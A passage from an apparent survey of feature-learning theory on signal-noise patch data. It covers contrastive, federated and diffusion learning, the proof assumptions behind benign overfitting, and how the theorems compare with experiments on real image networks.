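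Later work on images indirectly supports the multi-view idea. *Minimal Sufficient Views* (2024) finds that networks whose predictions rest on more separate pieces of evidence in an image tend to be more accurate. But it defines its views separately for each network and input, and states that they are not directly related to Allen-Zhu and Li's features. *Revisiting the Relationship between Adversarial and Clean Training* (2025) applies the multi-view model to adversarial training, where distillation has its own difficulties.

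### Contrastive learning: why a cleaner second modality helps

Contrastive learning trains a network on matched pairs, such as a photograph and its caption. The loss is low when the network responds similarly to the two members of a pair and differently to unmatched inputs. When the data are all of one kind, or modality, practitioners pair each input with an altered copy of itself.

*On the Comparison between Multi-modal and Single-modal Contrastive Learning* (Huang, Han and colleagues, 2024) studies both cases with ReLU filters. In the multi-modal case, an input in the first modality consists of the usual patches yμ and ξ, and its partner in the second modality has the same label but its own signal and noise, yμ̃ and ξ̃. In the single-modal case, the input is paired with an altered copy of itself that keeps the signal and adds only a little new noise to ξ, so the two share most of their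 noise.

The theorems assume that n·SNR² is of constant order in the first modality, and that the second modality has equally strong noise but a signal at least 2.66 times as long. Training brings the loss close to zero with either one modality or both. When a linear classifier is then trained on the filters' responses, its test error stays at a constant level if the filters were trained with one modality but tends to zero if they were trained with two.

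Early growth rates explain the difference. With one modality, the inner product with the signal grows at a rate proportional to ‖μ‖²/2, because only half of the examples activate a given filter, and memorisation of one example's noise grows in proportion to σ_p²d/n. The signal therefore grows faster if n·SNR² is above about 2. With two modalities, each network's update is multiplied by the other network's response. If x and x̃ are the two networks' inner products with their signals, then for some constant c

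x ← x + c·‖μ‖²·x̃

x̃ ← x̃ + c·‖μ̃‖²·x

Together they grow at the rate c·‖μ‖·‖μ̃‖. If the second signal is C times as long as the first, both networks learn their signals at C times the single-modality rate but memorise noise no faster, so the condition becomes C·n·SNR² > 2.

This rough calculation fits the simulation by Huang and colleagues, which used 100 examples, 2,000 dimensions and signals of length 5 and 15. In that simulation, n·SNR² is 1.25, which is below 2, and multiplying it by C = 3 gives 3.75, which is above 2. Test accuracy was about 50% with one modality and nearly 100% with two.

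By the same calculation, a second modality with an equally weak signal would not help, even though its noise is independent. The noise in a photograph and the noise in its caption always appear together in training, so the networks can memorise the combination.

The analysis uses some label information, because it requires the unmatched inputs to have different labels. The theorems also test the filters on data with a new signal vector, and they place an upper bound on its overlap with μ but no lower bound. Some overlap must be necessary, since filters that have learned μ hardly respond to a perpendicular signal. In the simulation, the two signals pointed in the same direction.

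Huang and colleagues ran an image test on coloured MNIST digits, with the link between colour and digit reversed at test time. Accuracy was 12.68% with one modality and 82.13% with two. The second modality represented a perfect caption that encoded both the colour and the digit, so it nearly gave the network the label. Real captions are much less informative.

### Federated learning: how averaging treats signal and noise

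In federated learning, many clients, such as phones or hospitals, train one network together without sharing their data. In the standard method, FedAvg, each client trains a copy for a few epochs, and a server averages the weights and sends the average back.

Huang, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Convergence and Generalization in Federated Learning through Feature Learning Theory*, give each of K clients n examples of two-patch data. Each client has one signal vector, drawn from a set of perpendicular vectors of equal length. Let χ be the number of clients with the same signal as a given client, including itself. For a ReLU network, they prove that FedAvg has a small test error on that client's data if

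(χ²/K) · n‖μ‖⁴ / (σ_p⁴d)

is large enough. A client that trains alone has the condition of Kou and colleagues, without the factor χ²/K.

The factor χ²/K comes from averaging the coefficients. Suppose all clients have trained for the same time, with signal coefficient γ and noise coefficients of size ρ. Only χ of the K clients have moved their filters along the signal, so its averaged coefficient is γχ/K. Each noise vector belongs to one client, so its coefficient falls to ρ/K. The averaged network contains nK noise vectors instead of n, but their effects on a new input partly cancel. Their total effect is about (ρ/K)·√(nK/d), which is 1/√K of the interference in a single client's network. Averaging therefore multiplies the ratio of signal to interference by χ/√K, and squaring this gives χ²/K.

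For 20 clients, the factors are:

| Clients with the same signal | FedAvg over all 20 | Averaging only those clients |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.25 | 5 |
| 20 | 20 | 20 |

FedAvg does as well as training on pooled data if all clients share a signal, but worse than training alone if they all have different signals. It breaks even with training alone when √K clients share a signal, which is between four and five here. The last column applies the same formula to the smaller group and shows why Huang and colleagues recommend giving more weight to similar clients.

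They tested this on images by estimating how similar the clients' learned class representations were and weighting the average accordingly. The two CIFAR-10 columns use different procedures for dividing the classes unevenly among the clients.

| Test accuracy | CIFAR-10, eight of the ten classes per client | CIFAR-10, random class proportions | Digits from five sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training alone | 20.08% | 38.60% | 82.00% |
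| FedAvg | 40.16% | 33.11% | 82.70% |
| Weighted FedAvg | 60.32% | 60.52% | 84.74% |

FedAvg did worse than training alone in one of the three settings, and weighting the clients improved it in all three. The digit experiments are closer to the theory because images with the same label look different from client to client, whereas in the CIFAR-10 experiments the clients differ in which classes they hold. FedBN, an existing method that lets each client keep its own normalisation layers, beat weighted FedAvg in all three settings. Combining FedBN with weighting gave the highest accuracy, so how to weight clients is only part of the problem.

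*Federated Learning from Vision-Language Foundation Models* (2024) extends the argument to clients that have both a common feature and features of their own. All K clients strengthen the common feature, but only those that share a particular feature strengthen it.

### Diffusion models: signal and noise in proportion

A diffusion model learns to generate data by learning to remove noise. The algorithm mixes each training example x₀ with fresh Gaussian noise ε, giving αx₀ + βε, and the network is trained to predict ε. This added noise is separate from the noise patch ξ, which is part of the example x₀.

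Han, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Feature Learning in Diffusion Models*, compare such a network with a classifier on the same two-patch data. Both use squared activations. The classifier switches sharply. If n·SNR² is above some constant, it learns the signal and its noise coefficients stay near zero, and below a smaller constant the reverse happens. For the diffusion model, they prove that training passes through a stationary point, where the gradient is zero, at which

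|⟨w, μ⟩| / |⟨w, ξ⟩| ≈ n·SNR²

up to a constant factor. When n·SNR² is near 1, the diffusion model therefore learns signal and noise about equally well.

The two networks differ because their filters grow in different ways. In the diffusion model, each filter w contributes an output of ⟨w, αx₀ + βε⟩²·w, up to scaling. The loss rewards agreement between this output and ε, and averaging over ε gives

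E[⟨w, αx₀ + βε⟩²·⟨w, ε⟩] = 2αβ·‖w‖²·⟨w, x₀⟩

This expression is linear in ⟨w, x₀⟩, so how far a step moves the filter towards a patch does not depend on how well the two are already aligned. Early in training, each step increases the filter's alignment with the signal in proportion to ‖μ‖² and with the noise in proportion to ‖ξ‖²/n, a ratio of n·SNR². In the classifier, each increase is proportional to the existing alignment, so alignment with both signal and noise grows exponentially.

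Suppose n·SNR² = 2. In the diffusion model, the signal's inner product becomes about twice as large as the noise's. In the classifier, if both start at 0.001 and grow exponentially, the signal at twice the noise's rate, the noise has reached only about 0.03 when the signal reaches 1.

Han and colleagues trained a classifier and a diffusion model on 30 examples with 1,000 dimensions, at n·SNR² = 0.75 and 6.75. The classifier learned mostly noise at the lower value and mostly signal at the higher one. In the diffusion model, the ratio of signal learning to noise learning was of the predicted order at both values. They also attached a patch of Gaussian noise to 100 MNIST images of zeros and ones. The classifier responded mainly to the noise when the digits were faint and mainly to the digits when they were clearer. The diffusion model reconstructed both the digit and the noise in either case.

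"Balanced" learning, as Han and colleagues use the term, means learning signal and noise in proportion, not necessarily in equal amounts. If n·SNR² is 0.01, the diffusion model also learns far more noise than signal. It learns the noise patch because it must reproduce the whole input. Han and colleagues suggest that this balance may explain why classifiers built from diffusion models resist adversarial perturbations, but the theorem doesn't cover how well the learned features classify new inputs.

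That may depend on how much noise the algorithm adds. *Understanding Representation Dynamics of Diffusion Models via Low-Dimensional Modeling* (2025) proves, for a different data model, that the features are most useful for classification at an intermediate noise level. At that level, the network suppresses most of the variation unrelated to the class but still preserves the class information. Han and colleagues treat the noise level as a constant, and their theorem gives a ratio of the same order throughout the range of noise levels it covers.

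### Shared patterns and individual ones

Most of these results use the argument behind the original two-patch theorems. When many examples, clients or views share a pattern, training repeatedly updates the weights in that pattern's direction, while the updates from individual noise are separate and partly cancel.

Which patterns count as shared depends on the training method as well as the data. In contrastive learning, if an altered copy keeps most of the original's noise, the two share that noise and training can reinforce it. In ordinary supervised training, once a network has fitted a class using one view, it gets little gradient for learning the other, even though nearly every example contains both. Distillation restores that gradient because the missed view helps the student match the teacher's soft outputs, even on examples it already classifies correctly.

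## How well do these results describe practical networks?

Most theorems about signal-noise data assume that the network has two layers, its output layer stays fixed, its weights start very small, the noise vectors are nearly perpendicular, and each example contains one clean signal. Practical networks meet few of these conditions. Some of the assumptions seem to matter only for the proofs, because the predicted effects also appear in simulations that violate them. The high dimension that makes the noise vectors nearly perpendicular is harder to dismiss as a technical convenience, because it affects how a network can memorise its training examples.

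### What the proofs need

The signal-noise decomposition requires filters that receive the input directly, so that each gradient step adds multiples of the same n + 1 vectors. In a deeper network, the second layer of filters receives the outputs of the first, which change during training, so its updates can't be written in terms of a fixed set of vectors. Both Cao and colleagues and Kou and colleagues leave deep networks to future work. Kou and colleagues mention an analysis of deep linear networks by Chatterji and Long (2022), but such networks can represent only linear functions.

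Fixing the output weights at +1/m and −1/m gives each filter a permanent sign. With correct labels, the signal coefficient γ therefore never decreases, and each noise coefficient moves in only one direction. If the output weights also changed, a filter's sign could flip, and its learning speed would vary with its output weight. Many later analyses keep the output layer fixed, including those by Huang and colleagues on label flips and by Jiang and colleagues on transformers.

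Small starting weights keep the network's outputs near zero during the first stage of training, so the proof can treat the loss derivatives as constant. They also explain where the enormous dimension in the 2022 theorem comes from. Let z₀ = σ_0σ_p√d be the typical starting inner product between a filter and a noise vector. For q = 3 and noise longer than the signal, the conditions of Cao and colleagues amount to

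n/√d ≤ z₀ ≤ 1/(m²n)

without logarithms. The lower limit keeps the starting values above the interference between noise vectors. Both limits can hold only if √d is at least m²n², which gives the condition that d must be at least of order m⁴n⁴. With n = 100 and m = 10, z₀ can be at most 0.0001, and the interference is that small only in about 10¹² dimensions.

Kou and colleagues need no lower limit on z₀, but their upper limit is √(n/d) divided by a large constant. Their simulations used PyTorch's default starting weights, which lie between −1/√d and 1/√d for a filter with d weights. This gives a z₀ of about 0.58 when σ_p = 1. With 20 examples and 100 dimensions, √(n/d) is 0.45, and it is smaller in higher dimensions. All of the runs therefore started above the limit, yet they showed both benign and harmful overfitting.

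The proofs rely on the noise vectors of different examples being nearly perpendicular to each other, which makes it possible to analyse the memorisation of each example separately. Kou and colleagues no longer require the noise to be perpendicular to the signal, but they still need this condition. Photographs probably violate it, because neighbouring pixels have similar values and much of the variation lies in a few directions, such as overall brightness. If one direction carries 30% of the noise variance, the typical cosine between two noise vectors is at least 0.3, however many dimensions there are. For noise spread evenly over 10,000 dimensions, it is 0.01. The number of pixels therefore overstates the dimension that matters for these proofs.

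Theorists have relaxed the assumption of one clean signal more than any other, adding wrong labels, rare features, several features per class, XOR labels and feature noise. But a signal is usually still a fixed vector, while photographs of a cow's head from two angles have different pixels. Treating the inputs as middle-layer activations helps only if the earlier layers already map both views to similar vectors, and the model leaves out the training of those layers.

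Shen and colleagues list further caveats to their theorem, including its special activation function, narrow network, full-batch training and fixed training time, but say that none seems essential. Chen and colleagues found the same threshold for mini-batch SGD as for full-batch gradient descent, which supports this view of full-batch training. The activation function is more likely to matter, because replacing a power above 2 with the ordinary ReLU greatly changes how strong a signal the network needs.

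### How large is the dimension in practice?

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images of 3,072 values each. The table compares these numbers with the conditions on d, leaving out constants and logarithms and taking m = 10.

| Condition | Dimension needed for 50,000 examples | Most examples allowed by 3,072 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues, q = 3: d > m⁴n⁴ | 6 × 10²² | Fewer than 1 |
| Kou and colleagues, ReLU: d > n² | 2.5 billion | 55 |
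| d > n, which Shen and colleagues believe is enough for their result | 50,000 | 3,072 |

The comparison is rough because d is the size of one patch, not of a whole image. The comparison is not much more favourable inside a network. A filter in the last layers of ResNet18 receives patches of 3 × 3 positions with 512 channels, or 4,608 values, and each image supplies many such patches.

The conditions are sufficient, so the conclusions may still hold when they are not met. Kou and colleagues also observed benign overfitting outside these conditions, but their simulations still used more dimensions than examples. With 50,000 examples and 3,072 dimensions, the interference in a filter built from the sum of all the noise vectors would be about √(50,000/3,072), or four, times as large as the correct term, so the filter could not fit the training data.

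Real networks nevertheless memorise 50,000 random labels on CIFAR-10. They must do so in some other way, presumably with many non-linear filters that each respond to a limited set of inputs. The theorems on noise memorisation do not describe that process, which may affect predictions on new inputs differently.

### Wrong labels in a fixed dimension

Karhadkar, Sietsema and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces*, keep the dimension fixed while the number of examples grows. They study smooth functions in general, rather than networks trained by gradient descent. The Sobolev norm measures the size of a function and of its derivatives up to order k, so a smooth function has a low norm. The theorem covers functions that fit every noisy label exactly and whose norm is at most γ times the lowest possible (this γ is unrelated to the signal coefficient). For a certain range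 of k, the error of every such function exceeds the optimum by at least a fixed amount, however many examples there are.

A smooth function that passes through a wrong label is also wrong in a small region around that point, because it cannot return to the correct value immediately. With n examples, each region has a volume of about 1/n. The number of wrong labels grows in proportion to n, so the total volume of these regions does not shrink as n increases.

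This argument gives a weaker guarantee for rougher functions. The guaranteed excess error is proportional to γ^(−pd/(kp−d)), where p is the power used to average the derivatives. In three dimensions with k = 2 and p = 2, this is γ⁻⁶, so doubling the allowed norm divides the guaranteed excess error by 64.

Park, Blöbaum and Kasiviswanathan (2025), in *Benign Overfitting of Two-Layer ReLU Networks in Fixed Dimension through Localized Initialization*, prove that a neural network can do this. The inputs lie on a sphere, and the network predicts a number instead of a class. A small share of the neurons start with ordinary Gaussian weights and learn a smooth estimate of the correct function. Each of the others responds at first only to a tiny cap of the sphere that contains at most one training point, and these neurons fit the remaining error there. The trained network computes a smooth function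 plus narrow spikes at the training points.

With n training examples in d dimensions and caps of size a, the spikes change the prediction on a new input by a root mean square of at most √(n·a^(d−1)). For 100 examples on an ordinary sphere in three dimensions, with a = 0.001, this bound is 0.01. Training is slow, since the required time grows roughly as n³. Practitioners do not initialise networks this way, and the proof works in the neural tangent kernel regime, where features hardly change during training.

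Together, the two results suggest that overfitting is benign only if fitting one wrong label changes the predictions on very few other inputs. In high dimension this happens automatically, because a new noise vector is almost perpendicular to the memorised ones. In low dimension the network needs narrow spikes, which a preference for smooth functions discourages. Karhadkar and colleagues cite a 2023 result by Kornowski and colleagues that fits this pattern, in which two-layer networks overfit benignly when the dimension exceeds n² by a logarithmic factor but show tempered overfitting in one dimension. Image networks may lie between these cases, which would agree with the tempered overfitting that Mallinar and colleagues measured.

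The training task can also rule out benign overfitting. *Benign Overfitting Does Not Occur in Diffusion Models* (2026) argues that it cannot occur in diffusion models in most practical settings. In the paper's linear example, the test loss first falls and then rises as the network becomes wider.

### Does each study choose the data that give its result?

Critics can object that theorists choose a data distribution that guarantees the effect they want to explain. The table lists the choices made in some of the main papers, omitting constants, logarithms and conditions on signal strength. In the table, ε is the target training loss.

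| Study | Activation | Noise | Feature noise | d must exceed | Phenomenon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues | Power q > 2 | Dense Gaussian | None | m⁴n⁴ for q = 3 | Benign and harmful overfitting |
| Kou and colleagues | ReLU | Dense Gaussian, flipped labels | None | n² | Benign overfitting with wrong labels |
| Zou and colleagues, Adam | Power q ≥ 3 | Gaussian on a few coordinates | In every example, wrong sign | n⁴ | Full-batch Adam generalises worse |
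| Shen and colleagues | Smoothed ReLU | One strong Gaussian patch, weaker background | In background patches, wrong sign | n² | Augmentation helps with rare features |
| Zou and colleagues, Mixup | Square | Gaussian patches | In every example, random class | n⁶ | Mixup helps with rare features |
| Chen and colleagues | ReLU | Gaussian patches, flipped labels | None | n² | SAM needs a weaker signal than SGD |
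| Huang and colleagues | Squared ReLU | Dense Gaussian | None | n² | Fresh label flips limit memorisation |
| Jiang and colleagues | Softmax attention | One strong Gaussian patch, others weaker | None | n⁴/ε⁴ | Benign and harmful overfitting in transformers |

The objection has some force. Feature noise appears in three of the studies. It reverses the learned signal in the Adam study, makes linear models fail in the augmentation study, and outweighs the rare features after ordinary training in the Mixup study. The other five results do not depend on feature noise, since their data contain none.

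The results depend just as much on the numerical settings. If the share of examples with rare features in the Mixup study were n^(−1/4) instead of n^(−3/4), ordinary training would learn those features before the noise, and Mixup would help little. Zou and colleagues say in a footnote that they picked parameters that work and that their choice is not unique.

The settings also differ too much to combine the theorems into one account of training. Kou and colleagues and Chen and colleagues use the same data model when inputs have two patches. Otherwise, no two rows of the table use the same data model with the same network.

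Zou and colleagues defend the data model in their Adam study by saying they believe it is the simplest one that captures the difference between the optimisers. A single example can disprove a general claim, such as that weight decay always removes this difference. A minimal example also isolates a mechanism, because a theorist can remove one ingredient and check whether the effect remains. But such an example does not show how often the mechanism operates in practice.

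The choice of data does not completely determine the conclusion. Tang and colleagues proved their small-batch result for Adam on the same distribution, which its creators had not designed to produce that result.

### Do networks learn signal before noise?

In these theorems, networks learn the signal first and memorise noise later only under certain conditions, which a popular summary of the theory omits. With activation powers q above 2, the order depends on n·SNR^q, and with ReLU the network learns both at once.

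Kubo, Uda and Iida (2026), in *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data*, provide evidence from images. They trained fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 with 30% wrong labels, using Adam and batches of 512. The largest network, with seven layers, went through three phases:

1. For about 100 epochs, it fitted only the correctly labelled images.
2. Up to about epoch 7,000, it also fitted the wrong labels, and its test loss rose.
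3. From then until training ended at epoch 100,000, its test loss fell again, although it still fitted the wrong labels.

The first phase supports the popular summary but conflicts with the ReLU theorem, in which the losses on correctly and wrongly labelled examples fall at roughly the same rate. They differ because the theorem's condition on the dimension makes memorised noise outweigh the signal on every training example, so the network fits all examples in much the same way, whatever their labels. On CIFAR-10, patterns shared between images seem to contribute more than memorisation in early training, so the theorem does not apply to the experiment.

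The third phase has no counterpart in that theorem either, because signal and noise keep the same proportion throughout. Two smaller networks fitted the training labels just as well, but their test loss did not recover in this way, so a perfect fit alone does not cause it. Kubo and colleagues found that the deeper layers increasingly separated correctly labelled images of a class from wrongly labelled ones. Correctly classified test images produced responses close to those of the correctly labelled training images. Magen and colleagues proved that attention similarly selects noise in wrongly labelled training examples but the signal in new inputs.

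Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, observed the opposite order. They trained networks on addition modulo 113, where the answer is the remainder when the sum is divided by 113. They used half of the 12,769 possible pairs for training and replaced some of the answers with wrong ones. In the first epochs of full-batch training, two-layer networks fitted the wrong answers slightly faster than the right ones. This happened with Adam, AdamW, Muon and SGD, and with a three-layer network on MNIST.

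Liu and Lu suggest that, under full-batch training, wrongly labelled examples can have larger gradients. With the logistic loss, if a network's output favours the true label by 1, the loss derivative g is 0.27 for a correctly labelled example and 0.73 for a wrongly labelled one, so the network memorises the wrongly labelled example's noise almost three times as fast. But that example also starts further from being fitted, so this calculation does not by itself explain why the network fits it first.

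Batch size might account for the disagreement between the two experiments, but they also differ in task, network and learning rate. Training the same network on the same noisy images with both small and full batches would separate these causes.

The arithmetic experiment better supports another part of the theory, that one filter can hold both a shared pattern and memorised noise. Liu and Lu split each neuron's weights into their strongest frequency, which carries the rule for addition, and a remainder. When 80% of the training answers were wrong, the full network performed badly on new pairs, but a network built from the strongest frequencies alone was almost perfect. The remainder mostly fitted the wrong answers. Sorting whole neurons into a generalising group and a memorising group worked less well. These findings are closer to the ReLU theorem, where every filter contains multiples of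 both the signal and the training noise, than to the results for higher powers, where a few filters outgrow the rest.

### What Gaussian data leave out

A Gaussian distribution is fully described by its mean and covariance. Real data also have higher-order structure, such as asymmetry, heavy tails and dependencies among many pixels. In *Learning Beyond the Gaussian Data*, Üre, Demir and Doğan (2026) trained a two-layer ReLU network to distinguish Gaussian inputs from inputs whose higher-order structure they could adjust. They tested it on those inputs and on Gaussian substitutes with the same mean and covariance. The network first used differences in mean and covariance, and only later the higher-order differences. The order was the same for synthetic images from a generator trained to imitate pictures of T-shirts.

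By this measure, the signal in the two-patch model is as simple as possible. The signal patch has mean μ in positive examples and −μ in negative ones, so the classes differ in their means. With XOR labels, the class means are equal and only the covariances differ. The models therefore cover the kinds of information that networks learn early, but leave out the higher-order patterns, such as combinations of edges, that object recognition probably depends on.

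Gaussian noise is also too unstructured to represent the background of a photograph. Grass, sky and fur recur across images, so a network can learn them as features even when they do not determine the label. In the basic model, the network can only memorise the background. Letting the noise vary differently in each class makes the model somewhat more realistic.

The exact Gaussian shape probably matters less than the independence between coordinates that usually comes with it. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) studies linear regression on inputs that need not be Gaussian, as long as their coordinates are independent and extreme values are rare. Images don't meet the independence condition, because the values of neighbouring pixels are related.

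### Which predictions have researchers tested?

If a model was designed to produce a familiar pattern, reproducing that pattern is weak evidence that the model describes practical networks. Practitioners already knew that Adam often generalises worse than SGD on images, that ensembles improve accuracy and that adversarial training overfits. Theorists later proved these effects on patch data.

Successful predictions are stronger evidence when they go beyond the pattern the theory was built to explain. Stopping Mixup early worked on CIFAR-10, as the theory suggested. Adam's test error rose with batch size, though those runs also differed in their number of steps. The most informative experiments change the proposed cause directly. Shen and colleagues moved an artificial row of pixels in otherwise unchanged photographs, and Lee and Chung replaced learnable training images with ones the network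 could not learn robustly.

Researchers have rarely tested the thresholds outside synthetic data, because nobody can divide a photograph into signal and noise and measure its SNR. In the closest attempts, they added noise to MNIST digits, which are much simpler than photographs.

Researchers could test whether these results describe practical networks by using photographs as the noise. They would attach a patch containing μ or −μ to each photograph and let only that patch determine the label. They would then know the signal exactly, while the noise would have the structure of real images. Halving the length of μ should multiply the number of examples needed by 16 according to the ReLU theorem, by 8 according to the theorem for q = 3, and by 4 according to the theorem for attention. Repeating the test with deeper networks would show whether any of these factors still holds.

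With the same data, researchers could measure memorisation without knowing a filter's coefficients. After training, they could replace the photograph in each training example with a new one, keep the signal patch and record how far the network's confidence in the label falls. If SAM and fresh label flips work as their theorems describe, confidence should fall less in networks trained with them than in networks trained by ordinary gradient descent. If an ordinary ReLU network overfits benignly as Kou and colleagues describe, its confidence should fall sharply even though its test error is low.
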